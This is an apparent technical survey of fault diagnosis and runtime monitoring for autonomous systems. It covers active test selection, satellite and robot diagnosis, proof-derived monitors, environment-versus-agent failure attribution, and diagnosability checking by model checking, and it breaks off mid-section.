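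Measuring X gives 6, which rules out [M1]. The program removes every candidate that predicted another value and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which raises [A1] to .942. The next most likely candidates are six pairs of faults, including the true pair, at just under .01 each.

The program then measures Y and gets 4. M2 receives 2 and 3, so it should output 6 and must be broken. A1 receives 6 and 4 and correctly outputs 10, so the probability that A1 alone is broken drops from .942 to zero. Only two of the six pairs, [A2,M2] and [M2,M3], implied this result, and their combined probability before the measurement was about 2%. When Z measures 6, M3 appears to be working, and the probability of [A2,M2] rises to .970.

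The figure of .942 was calculated correctly. If parts fail independently one time in a hundred, A1 alone is the right answer in most circuits with those readings. But de Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as .9, or higher if mistakes are expensive. At .9, the program would have stopped after measuring X, and an engineer would have replaced a healthy adder.

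The rule also looks only one measurement ahead. *Random vs. Best-First* (Rodler, 2022) notes that finding the best whole sequence is intractable in general. *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* (Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, 2010) reports that earlier work proved looking one step ahead is optimal on average under conditions such as equal test costs and equally likely faults. It also reports that this approach worked well in practice on a range of circuits.

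### When the assumptions fail

De Kleer and Williams assume that measuring does not affect the machine, that a measured quantity keeps its value, and that every measurement uses the same resources. All three assumptions can fail on a planetary rover. Driving a suspect wheel may damage it further, a loose connector may work during the test and fail afterward, and a short drive uses more energy than reading a status register.

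#### Unequal costs and tests that change the machine

Differences in the resources that tests use are the easiest to handle. The program can divide each test's expected information gain, which is the expected drop in entropy, by the resources the test uses. It may then run a less informative test first because that test uses fewer resources. The program still evaluates only one step at a time, so it can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together.

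Many machines also have no accessible points inside, so nobody can measure X directly. Feldman and colleagues instead have the program change the control inputs and watch the outputs. It looks for input settings that should leave the fewest candidates, counting only those with the smallest number of faults. Standard factory testing of chips, by contrast, generates inputs to check one particular part. Feldman and colleagues' model is static, however, so the outputs depend only on the current inputs. The program has to plan ahead when an action changes what the system can safely do next.

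#### Noisy tests and intermittent faults

The original rule permanently eliminates any candidate that a test result contradicts, which is too strict if tests are unreliable or a fault comes and goes. Zheng, Rish and Beygelzimer (2005), in *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation*, studied computer networks in which test messages pass through several machines. Their model includes a probability that a test will miss each fault, so a clean result makes the fault less likely without ruling it out. If a part has a 50% chance of being faulty and tests miss the fault 40% of the time, one clean test lowers the chance to 29%, and a second lowers it to 14%.

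The same calculation works for an intermittent fault that appears at random, as long as each test is independent of the last. It doesn't work for a connector that fails only when hot, because ten passed tests in the cold give hardly more evidence than one. The program would need temperature in its model and a test that warms the connector. Mode estimation can also represent a fault that clears by itself by giving the part some probability of returning to normal at each step.

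#### Larger systems

A large system has too many possible diagnoses for a program to compute the entropy exactly. Zheng and colleagues approximated it by passing probabilities between neighbouring parts of the model. On simulated networks of 485 nodes, the average error was at most 2%, and tests chosen this way reduced uncertainty practically as much as those chosen by exact calculation.

*Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction* (Siddiqi and Huang, 2011) describes a method that chooses measurements without listing candidates. It first compiles the system's probabilities into a logical form that a computer can query quickly. It then finds the part most likely to be broken and measures that part's most uncertain value. Siddiqi and Huang had tried measuring the most uncertain value anywhere in the system, but this worked poorly because huge numbers of unlikely candidates distorted the estimates.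 For larger circuits, the method treats a self-contained group of parts as one part and looks inside only if the group turns out to be faulty. For the largest circuits, they also replaced some parts in the model with several copies, which let more of the circuit fall into groups. The method then handled every circuit in a standard benchmark set except one, whose flat structure had no useful groups.

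The more common shortcut uses a sample of candidate diagnoses, usually the most probable ones. Rodler compares this to predicting an election by polling only professors. In his example with four candidate diagnoses, the entropy rule prefers a measurement that splits the probability 55 to 45 over one that splits it 72 to 28. When the sample leaves out the most likely diagnosis, the estimated splits for the two measurements roughly swap, and the program picks the worse one. A search for the most probable diagnoses would not leave that one out, but the example shows that the choice of measurement can depend on which diagnoses the program has found.

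### Active diagnosis as planning

An action taken for diagnosis can use up fuel, interrupt the mission or make the fault worse. Chanthery and colleagues therefore treat active diagnosis as the problem of planning a sequence of actions that distinguishes between candidate diagnoses without seriously disturbing the mission. They see three occasions for it on a satellite: a health check before anything goes wrong, diagnosis just after a fault if the response can wait, and a later investigation.

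The program ActHyDiag starts from a model of the system's states, the events that move it between states, and the cost of each action. Before the run, it works out which sets of states would fit each possible sequence of observations. For every fault, it gives each set one of four main labels: the fault has occurred, it has not occurred, some future observations could settle whether it has, or none could. The satellite uses the last label to avoid tests that could not settle the question.

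If the question can be settled, the program searches a tree that branches on the available actions and their possible observations. This produces a conditional plan, such as "close port 1, check the network, and if it is still blocked, close port 2". Unlike the one-step rule, the search can select a first action that reveals nothing if it makes a decisive test possible later. Engineers then translate the plan into an on-board control procedure, a script that the satellite's computer can run by itself.

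#### A blocked satellite network

The test case was a spacecraft network in which up to six instruments send science data through routers to a mass memory. A faulty instrument can send a packet so large that it blocks the other instruments' traffic. Healthy instruments then also fail to respond to the health check that the computer sends every second, so the missing responses don't show which instrument is faulty. When the origin of a fault is unclear like this, ground operators typically switch off equipment one unit at a time, and the spacecraft can be out of service for hours or days.

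Chanthery and colleagues tried the generated plan on a physical test bench built by Thales Alenia Space, a satellite manufacturer. They reported two tests in which they injected a fault into instrument 3. The plan correctly identified instrument 3 when the fault persisted, but wrongly identified instrument 1 when the fault was transient. The researchers attributed the mistake to limitations of the prototype and too few observations of the network. Transient faults are difficult for any plan of this kind because a network that recovers just after a port closes may have recovered for another reason.

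Size is another obstacle, as the table of labelled states grew from 304 entries for three instruments to 5,344 for four. A conditional plan can also become too long for the satellite's memory, and engineers would need many test cases to validate it. The bench could not test several faults at once. Its computer was also not representative of one on a satellite, so the trial provides little evidence about speed or memory use in flight. The planner does not account for time, so the engineers had to add delays by hand.

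#### Diagnosing without stopping the mission

Chanthery and colleagues' method suspends the affected operation while the plan runs. One alternative is to forbid actions that would lead to states where faults look alike, but a satellite may need those actions for its mission. Another is *pervasive diagnosis*, in which the machine keeps working and chooses a way of doing its job that also provides evidence. Feldman and colleagues describe its use on a copier, where a failed attempt does little harm. Chanthery and colleagues reject it for satellites because a failure could mean losing the spacecraft.

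### Robots that move or probe to find a cause

Recent robot experiments apply the same ideas to cameras, motion and software. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with a single camera. Its images can go bad because the scene is moving too fast, the lens is damaged, or the view has too little visible detail. The program summarises the images in six numbers, such as sharpness and the count of recognisable points. It estimates how these numbers would be distributed under each fault, and gives each possible turn of the spacecraft a score:

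score(u) = Σ wᵢ · EI(u | fault i) − λ · P(u)

The weight wᵢ is the current probability of fault *i*. EI, or "effective information", measures how far the numbers expected under that fault after turn *u* differ from the normal numbers and from those expected under the other faults. P(u) is a penalty for straying too far from the planned trajectory, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Because EI adds up the differences, a turn can score well by separating one pair of faults very clearly while leaving another pair alike. The entropy rule suffers less from this because its score stops rising once a pair is fully separated.

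Every method, including the passive ones, found the cause of severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its turns succeeded with mild faults. Random turns did worse, so the benefit came from choosing informative movements, not just from moving. The study covers three simulated cases, each with a mild and a severe version, and assumes only one fault at a time.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) reports more trials on a simpler system, a simulated pair of water tanks with three possible leaks. Each configuration was run 500 times, and on average the model lacked the true fault in a fifth of cases. Active tests brought the rate of failed identifications close to zero, while passive observation reduced it more slowly. The average delay was about the same for both.

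A penalty like the one Han and colleagues use discourages risky movements but still allows them when they are expected to provide enough information. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a stricter planner, which chooses movements that help distinguish actuator faults from sensor faults while keeping the probability of harm below a set level. In tests on a free-floating spacecraft simulator, the planner isolated faults faster than passive or short-sighted methods and avoided collisions more reliably.

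*Fly-by-Code* (2026) allows much riskier tests. A language model writes programs for a flying robot that handles objects, including short "Probe" programs that test why an attempt failed. A probe may try to lift more than the robot can, because the environment is reset before the next attempt. A robot in the field has no such reset, so its planner would have to account for possible damage when choosing a test.

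*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) compares ways to choose tests by putting known software faults into a simulated wheeled robot. The diagnostic program has a list of possible causes and a test budget of 12 units. A status check uses 1 unit, for example, and a drive along a long straight uses 2. Choosing tests by expected information gain per unit found the cause in all 94 tasks, while choosing at random found it in 69. Almost all of the difference came from tasks with one fault, where random choice solved 22 of 44. Random choice solved 47 of the 50 tasks with two faults, because even random tests usually provided enough evidence.

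Dan gave both procedures the simulator's exact output for every possible cause, an advantage that real robots lack. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that had to predict those outputs itself, chose its own tests and was right on 42 of the 94 tasks. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, the tests it had run were enough to identify the cause. In one run from an earlier task set, it ruled out a missing speed cap because the robot's top speed on a straight was normal, but another line of code would have limited the speed even without the cap. When the model could use the simulator to see what any cause would produce, it was right every time.

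## Theory and simulation: checking the environment against design assumptions

When a machine's surroundings violate a design assumption, a program has to check the surroundings against that assumption to find the cause of the problem, because testing the machine's parts won't reveal it.

Engineers usually argue for safety in the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G", where A is a set of assumptions and G is the guarantee. They call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write it as

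(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is a guarantee about a model *m* and the data *x* that engineers used to design it, and G is the matching guarantee about the real system *w* in its environment *e*. The letter *u* stands for *m*, *x*, *w* and *e* together. A proof establishes Ĝ, and the assumptions A connect it to the real world. If A is false, the proof is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the real system.

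Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a level road. Its sensors can detect a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, and it starts braking half a second later. The designers guarantee that it will stop in time, assuming a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.7. The braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where *v* is the speed and *g* is 9.81 m/s². With friction of 0.7, the car needs about 29 m. With friction of 0.3, it needs about 68 m. The half-second delay adds 10 m in both cases, so the car stops with 11 m to spare on the first road and hits the obstacle on the second. Its brakes, sensors and software all worked as designed.

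### From a written assumption to an alarm

A monitor needs a measurable quantity, and a car cannot measure friction directly. It can instead brake fully and measure its deceleration, which is then roughly the friction coefficient times *g*. Gentle braking gives only a lower bound. If the car slows at 2 m/s² without slipping, the friction coefficient is at least 0.2, but it could be much higher.

After the delay, the car has 40 m left to stop, so the guarantee requires a friction coefficient of only 0.51. The designers' figure of 0.7 was cautious, and a monitor that enforced it exactly would raise alarms on roads where the car could still stop.

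Sensor error reduces this margin. If the friction estimate can be off by 0.1 in either direction, a reading of 0.55 could mean a true value of 0.45, so the alarm has to sound at any reading below 0.61. But a road with friction of 0.7 can produce a reading of 0.60, so the monitor will sometimes raise an alarm even when the designers' assumption holds.

A slow drift can also stay hidden within measurement error. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use the example of an aircraft that measures the speed of another aircraft flying at constant speed. Suppose each reading can be off by 0.1 and the readings are 0.45, 0.57 and 0.69. A monitor that compares only the latest two readings misses the drift, because two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. But no constant speed fits all three readings, since the first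 allows a speed of at most 0.55 and the third requires at least 0.59. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor keeps a running range of speeds that fit all the readings so far, and raises an alarm when no speed is left.

The alarm must also come early enough for the response to work. Suppose the car detects that friction is 0.3 only when its wheels start to slip. To be able to stop within 50 m again, it would have to slow to about 15.7 m/s, which takes about 26 m of braking on that surface. For most of that distance, it could not stop for an obstacle that had just come into view. To keep the guarantee, it needs a warning before it reaches the ice, perhaps from a temperature sensor or another car.

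### Writing assumptions that a program can check

*Runtime verification* makes such checks formal. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) defines it as checking whether one execution belongs to the set of executions that a property allows. Unlike a proof, it covers only the execution it observes.

Engineers often write the property in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within two seconds" to ordinary logic. For the car, it could be:

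always (full braking → within 0.3 seconds, deceleration ≥ 6 m/s²)

Whenever the car brakes fully, the monitor starts a 0.3-second timer and raises an alarm if the deceleration doesn't reach 6 m/s², which corresponds to the friction threshold of 0.61, before the time runs out. Without the time limit, the monitor could never report a violation, because the car might still reach that deceleration later. A single violation disproves the claim that the car always decelerates this quickly under full braking, but driving without violations can't prove that the claim will hold on the next road.

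The formula can refer only to quantities the program has. Many robots now act on learned representations of camera images, with no explicit list of objects and their speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a way to specify and monitor the behaviour of such systems. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a related method in which a program between the system and its environment intercepts outputs that would violate the property, instead of only raising an alarm.

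The conditions for which a manufacturer or regulator approves an automated vehicle, often called its operational design domain, are also assumptions. They might limit it to motorways, daylight and dry weather. The vehicle can check the first two with a map and a clock, but recognising a wet road requires perception, which can be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. The entries for the car show how much a phrase like "dry weather" leaves unspecified.

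| What to specify | Possible entry for the car |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At 20 m/s, road friction is at least 0.51 |
| Signal and update rate | Friction estimate, ten times a second |
| Decision rule | Alarm if the estimate is below 0.61 |
| Response and deadline | Start slowing within 0.5 seconds, to a speed from which the car can stop within 50 m |
| Authority | The car slows by itself; a remote operator approves the return to full speed |

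*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as more frequent replanning or human intervention, which can show that safety margins are shrinking before anything fails. Monitors can fail too, for example because their data are out of date or operators receive too many alerts, so the paper calls for local protection that keeps working when a central monitor or remote service fails.

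Current practice seems to be simpler. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a small survey with 34 respondents, found that the most common way to monitor a running system was to check variables against allowed ranges, which 29% selected. Another 21% monitored requirements. A range check can miss a violated assumption if every variable stays within its allowed range.

### Deriving the monitor from a proof

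Engineers who write monitors by hand can forget a condition or check it too late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor from a model already proved safe. The proved statement has the form φ → [α*]ψ, which means that if the system starts in a state satisfying φ, every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, ends in a state satisfying ψ.

The main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds at most *m* litres, and a controller chooses the net flow *f*, between −1 and 1 litre per second. It chooses again at least every ε seconds, so the model allows a flow of at most (m − x)/ε, where *x* is the current amount of water. With 9.6 litres in a 10-litre tank and up to one second between choices, the limit is 0.4 litres per second.

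The obvious monitor for a tank, which checks that it holds no more than 10 litres, detects a problem only after the tank has overflowed. A car that checks only whether it is at least a foot from other vehicles also detects danger too late. Unlike ordinary software, which can often abandon a bad operation, a moving car cannot go back and try something else.

ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain the change from one reading to the next. For the tank, the condition is

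−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε and x₁ = x₀ + f·t

where x₀ is the previous level, x₁ is the current level and *t* is the time between them. The monitor also checks that neither level is negative and that *t* is between 0 and ε. A real tank needs some slack in the equation, because the model ignores effects such as flow disturbances in the pipes. ModelPlex uses three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect. If the limit is 0.4 and the controller chooses 0.7, the monitor replaces this with an action that engineers have proved safe.
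- The model monitor checks what happened afterwards. If the level was 9.0 litres, the flow was 0.4 and the tank holds 9.7 litres a second later, the model cannot explain 0.3 of those litres.
- The prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model before the next reading. If the true flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, it permits at most 0.3 when the tank holds 9.6 litres.

The third monitor is needed because the second detects a departure from the model only after it has happened, when the tank may already be overflowing. The third monitor works only if engineers can set a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Mitsch and Platzer note that no safety guarantee is possible without such a limit.

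A theorem prover does the difficult work offline by turning the logical condition into an arithmetic formula, so the running system only has to insert its latest readings. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) generated monitors for models of aircraft, a water tank, trains, road traffic and a robot, and simulated the first three. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof to the executable code and tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. These tests show that the monitors can run, but the safety claim rests on the proofs and their assumptions.

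A monitor can also help when the control software is a black box. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) studied a robot that must keep revisiting every part of an area. Uncertainty about each part grows until the robot observes it again. Computing one safe set of states for a large area is difficult, so they computed a small set for each part offline and had the monitor check all of them together while the robot ran. They showed that this combined check gives the same answer as the full set if certain independence assumptions hold, and applied it to a real robot patrolling a labyrinth.

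### Bad surroundings, bad sensors and bad decisions

An alarm from the model monitor does not show what caused it. Mitsch and Platzer list possible causes, including a wrong control action, sensor error, unexpected physical behaviour and use outside the specified environment, but leave diagnosis to other work.

The controller monitor can narrow down the cause. If it rejected the decision, the control software is the first thing to check. If it accepted the decision but the model monitor then raised an alarm, the decision was acceptable given the readings, and the cause is more likely to be the surroundings, the hardware, a sensor or the model.

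Faulty sensors need a separate check because the proofs in the 2018 paper assume that every sensor stays within its stated error. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers. For example, the car's accelerometer may show weak deceleration during full braking. If the road is slippery, the wheels slow much faster than the car. If the brakes are worn, the wheels and the car slow together, but too gently. If satellite positioning shows that the car is slowing normally, the accelerometer is probably wrong.

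None of these checks shows whether a better decision could have avoided the failure. For example, a car may have slid on ice because it was driving too fast for the weather, or because the ice was impossible to avoid.

### AIProbe: does any safe plan exist?

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, address this question with a program called AIProbe. It runs offline and needs a simulator, but no access to the inside of the system under test, which they call the agent. It works in three steps:

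1. It generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each parameter, such as an obstacle's position, into equal intervals and sampling from every interval.
2. A separate planner searches for a safe sequence of actions for each task. It tries actions in the simulator and does not use the agent's model.
3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one of them, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the planner found no safe plan, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

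The researchers generated 10,000 combinations of environment and task for each random seed. They tested standard agents and versions with deliberate defects, such as one that could not perceive lava. The table gives averages over 10 seeds.

| Simulated task | Safe plan found | No safe plan found | Failures by standard agent | Failures by agent lacking key information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
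| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Flying between pipes (Flappy Bird) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |

In the lava test, the standard agent failed 68% of the tasks, but every task it failed had no solution, so retraining it would not have helped.

Oddly, the defective agent in the aircraft task failed less often than the standard one. Mehta and colleagues explain that the defective versions flew faster and so avoided collisions. But the paper's tables give totals for the standard aircraft agent ranging from 54 to 483 failures, and at the lower figure the defective agent would have failed more often. The paper's failure counts for this task are therefore weak evidence.

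The planner also limits what AIProbe can establish. Finding a safe plan proves that a task is possible in the simulator, but a failed search may only mean that the planner ran out of time. In Flappy Bird, about 7,700 of the 10,000 searches timed out, with limits of up to an hour and a half each. The researchers could not classify failures for a fifth task, a walking robot, because the planner requires the same actions to have the same result each time and the robot's simulator was not fully deterministic.

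A safe plan can exist even when a design assumption is violated. In the braking example, friction of 0.3 violates the assumption, but if the car can slow down before it reaches the ice, a safe plan exists and AIProbe would attribute the failure to the agent. The attribution therefore depends on where the task starts. If the test began with the car already on the ice at 20 m/s and an obstacle 50 m ahead, the car could not stop in time, and AIProbe would attribute the failure to the environment unless the car could steer around the obstacle. The planner can also discover the ice by trying actions in the simulator, whereas a real car may have had no way to detect it.

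### Which parts of the environment caused the failure?

AIProbe does not explain why a task is impossible. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, look for the particular features of an environment that led to a failure. They studied simulated cars that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles, and separated two kinds of explanation:

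- A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are absent. It helps engineers reproduce a failure.
- A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash. It helps engineers avoid the failure.

In their example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not cause it. An engineer who found only the first set could easily make the wrong repair.

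Trying every set of obstacles to find a necessary explanation soon takes too many simulations. Yaacov and colleagues' program first tries removing 50 random sets, and ranks each obstacle by the smallest set containing it whose removal prevented the crash. It then removes obstacles in order of rank until the crash no longer occurs, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed.

They tested it on 15 track settings in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes per setting and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They barred the program from removing the obstacle the car hit, since that would be a trivial answer. It needed fewer simulations than exhaustive search in every comparison, but the size of the reduction varied widely. In one setting with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 301 runs to 76, while in another with 19 it fell only from 340 to 324. The hardest settings still took more than 2,000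 runs, so the method suits analysis after a failure but not a car that has to react within half a second.

Yaacov and colleagues also used the explanations to find small changes to a scene that would prevent the crash. With 400 simulations per case, their method and random search both succeeded every time in the simpler simulator. In the more demanding one, their method sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than random search or an earlier method. Its changes were usually the smallest of the three.

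The method treats the controller as a black box and considers only obstacles as causes, so it doesn't determine whether the environment or the controller was to blame. It produces a list of obstacles even for a crash that a competent driver would have avoided. Preventing the original crash also doesn't guarantee a safe run, because the car may hit something else. AIProbe could help assign blame, since its planner can check whether the original scene had a safe route.

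### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Designers add a monitor for road friction only if they realise that friction matters. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, by Müller, Jung and colleagues, reviewed safety methods published between 2016 and April 2020 and found that methods applied at design time rely on a fixed list of hazards and cannot adapt to unknown scenarios.

One reply is to record assumptions more carefully. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They found that papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly. They recommend describing and testing these assumptions, along with the starting states a guarantee requires and the uncertainty it allows for. They excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because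 no observation could prove them false, which also means a monitor could not check them.

Deriving monitors from proofs reduces the risk of forgetting an assumption that the proof uses. The monitors can also detect the effects of conditions that nobody considered. The water tank model does not include rain, but rain would make the level rise faster than the model predicts, and the model monitor would raise an alarm. A monitor can help only if the condition affects something the system measures, and does so early enough for the system to respond. For example, ice has little effect on a car travelling straight at constant speed until the driver or the software brakes.

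Engineers can also search for missing assumptions before deployment. If AIProbe finds a cluster of environments with no safe plan, engineers can add a condition that excludes those environments. The search covers only the parameters engineers gave it, so it will not find hazards that the simulator leaves out. For learned components, monitors can instead test whether new inputs resemble the training data, without needing a list of every possible difference.

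According to Mitsch and Platzer, frequent alarms show that the model is inadequate and that engineers should revise it. For the car, engineers could replace a fixed friction value with one that depends on temperature and rain. A monitor could then check an assumption that was previously unwritten.

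## Proof and model checking: whether faults can be told apart and the diagnoser is correct

A program that diagnoses a machine can be wrong for three main reasons. The sensors may not provide enough information to tell one fault from another. The model may describe the machine incorrectly. Or the program may draw a wrong conclusion from adequate readings and a correct model. Engineers need to know which of these has happened, because the remedy may be a new sensor, a corrected model or a software fix.

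Lindsey and Pecheur (2003), in *Simulation-Based Verification of a Propulsion Feed Subsystem via Livingstone PathFinder*, divide the sources of error in Livingstone slightly more finely. They separate bugs in the reasoning program from searches that stop too early to save time or memory. They also list integration errors, in which the diagnostic program doesn't interact properly with the system around it. They worry less about bugs in the reasoning program than about errors in the model, because many projects share the program but each has to write its own model.

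Engineers can use *model checking* to look for some of these errors before launch. A model checker explores every state a model can reach and reports any run that violates a stated requirement.

### Runs that look the same

To find out whether the sensors are good enough, researchers often describe the machine as a *discrete-event system*, which has a set of states and moves between them when events occur. Some events are observable, such as commands and sensor readings, while others, including faults, are hidden. A run is one possible sequence of events. The diagnostic component, called a *diagnoser*, receives only the observable events.

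Cassez (2009), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, defines diagnosability using a number of steps, Δ. A system is Δ-diagnosable if some diagnoser raises no alarm on any run without a fault, and raises one on every run that has continued for at least Δ steps after a fault. Such a diagnoser exists exactly when

Obs(Faulty≥Δ) ∩ Obs(NonFaulty) = ∅

Faulty≥Δ is the set of runs that are at least Δ steps past a fault, NonFaulty is the set of fault-free runs, and Obs keeps only the observable events of each run. The formula requires that no run in Faulty≥Δ has the same sequence of observable events as a run in NonFaulty. A system is *diagnosable* if the formula holds for some finite Δ.

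Suppose a controller tells a valve to open and close in turn, and the valve may stick while it is closed.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Command "open" | Open |
| Open | Command "close" | Closed |
| Closed | Valve sticks (hidden) | Stuck, awaiting "open" |
| Stuck, awaiting "open" | Command "open" | Stuck, awaiting "close" |
| Stuck, awaiting "close" | Command "close" | Stuck, awaiting "open" |

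The diagnoser receives the same endless sequence of "open", "close", "open", "close" whether the valve never sticks or sticks before the first command. No value of Δ is large enough to tell the two cases apart, so the system is not diagnosable, even with a better program.

With an added flow sensor that reports immediately after each command, a healthy valve produces "open, flow" and then "close, no flow". A stuck valve produces "open, no flow", which a healthy one never does. The next command after the valve sticks is always "open", so the diagnoser can recognise the fault after one step.

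This result depends on how the controller uses the valve. If the controller can also leave the valve closed for any length of time, the system is no longer diagnosable. The sensor detects no flow whether the closed valve is healthy or stuck, so the fault can stay hidden for longer than any chosen Δ, even though the sensor would still reveal it at the next "open" command.

Timing can distinguish a faulty run from a normal one even when both show the same observable events. In an example that Cassez takes from earlier work, an event *a* is followed by an event *b*. In a normal run, *b* comes at most 3 time units after *a*. In a faulty run, the fault occurs more than α time units after *a*, and *b* comes after the fault. If α is 3, *b* always comes more than 3 time units after *a* in a faulty run, so its timing shows whether the fault has occurred. If α is 2 and *b* comes 2.7 time units after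 *a*, the run could be normal or faulty, and nothing that happens later can show which.

Checking diagnosability takes much less computation than building a diagnoser. For a discrete-event system, the time Cassez's check takes grows with the square of the model's size, because it examines pairs of states. A diagnoser must track sets of states, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the model's size.

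Looking at pairs also gives a limit on the delay. If a faulty run and a fault-free run match for long enough, they must return to an earlier pair of states and can then repeat that loop forever. A system with *n* states is therefore diagnosable within 2*n*² steps or not at all. For the four-state valve, the limit is 32 steps.

### The twin-plant method

In *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003) showed how to compare runs with standard model checkers. They make two copies of the model, give both the same commands and require both to produce the same sensor readings, but let their hidden states differ. The model checker then searches for a *critical pair*, two matching runs that end in states the diagnoser needs to tell apart. The double model is called a twin plant because engineers call the controlled machine the "plant".

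For the valve without a flow sensor, the search soon succeeds:

| Event | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Closed | Closed |
| First valve sticks (hidden) | Stuck | Closed |
| Both receive "open" | Stuck | Open |
| Both receive "close" | Stuck | Closed |

With the flow sensor, the step in which both copies receive "open" is impossible, because one copy would report flow and the other would not.

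In the general method, engineers choose two sets of states, c₁ and c₂. To check whether a diagnoser can detect faults, they put the faulty states in one set and the healthy states in the other. To check whether it can tell two faults apart, they give each fault its own set. The model checker looks for a run of the double model that satisfies

F (c₁(x₁) ∧ c₂(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the states of the two copies and F means "at some point".

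Cimatti and colleagues proved that a diagnoser can keep the two sets apart if and only if no critical pair exists. The best possible diagnoser lists every state that fits the observations so far. This list will at some point include states from both sets if a critical pair exists, but never otherwise. When it does, the diagnoser cannot safely remove the states from either set, because any of them could be the actual state.

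The method allows no delay, so the valve fails the check even with the flow sensor. After it sticks, its readings match those of a healthy valve until the next command. Engineers can handle this by adding a *context*, a set of conditions on the starting states and on the runs to compare. For the valve, they would compare the two copies only after an "open" command.

A context can also limit each copy to one fault. Without this limit, if a stuck valve produces the same readings as two sensors failing together, the model checker reports a critical pair, however unlikely the double failure is, because the method does not account for probability.

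#### Results on a spacecraft model

Cimatti and colleagues tried the method on Livingstone's model of the main propulsion system of the X-34, a prototype NASA space vehicle. The model had about 800 variables. Doubling it and merging equivalent variables left about 600 state variables.

Model checkers that use binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets of states, found no answer within 24 hours, although some had handled single models very efficiently. A model checker that uses SAT solving, which looks for values that make a logical formula true, solved every problem in less than two seconds. The researchers explain that SAT solving suits Livingstone models because these models tend to have a huge number of states but only a few steps between them.

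While refining one property, they noticed unexpected behaviour in the X-34 model and traced it to a missing statement. Other engineers had tested the model repeatedly without finding the error. The paper reports running times but does not list which faults the X-34's sensors could distinguish. The paper is therefore good evidence that engineers can run the check on a real model, but not that the vehicle had the right sensors.

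Engineers can use a critical pair to identify a situation where they may need another sensor. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes related work on automatically finding the lowest-cost set of observations that guarantees diagnosability.

### Stating what a diagnoser can know

Logicians write K φ to mean that an observer knows φ. Here, this means that φ is true in every situation that fits the observer's information. With this operator, engineers can express diagnosability without making a second copy of the model. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems*, write it as

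AG (K ¬c₁ ∨ K ¬c₂)

where AG means "always, in every run". At every moment, the diagnoser must be able to rule out one of the two sets of states.

They tested the formula on a Livingstone example, a circuit with a power source, seven circuit breakers and four LEDs. The diagnoser could not detect faults reliably because a breaker in its normal "off" state could look the same as a faulty one. It also could not distinguish recoverable faults from unrecoverable ones, which a program would need to do before choosing a repair.

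The check by Raimondi and colleagues took 2.4 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the twin-plant method, but the two programs solved slightly different problems. Raimondi and colleagues used a diagnoser with no memory of earlier observations, while the twin-plant method assumes a diagnoser with a memory of all of them.

### Requirements for alarms

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, developed a language for specifying a diagnoser's alarms. Each requirement includes an alarm A, a condition β that the alarm should report, and a permitted delay. The condition can be a fault or another hidden fact, such as that a battery has at some point run flat. Discussions with industrial experts led the researchers to three kinds of delay:

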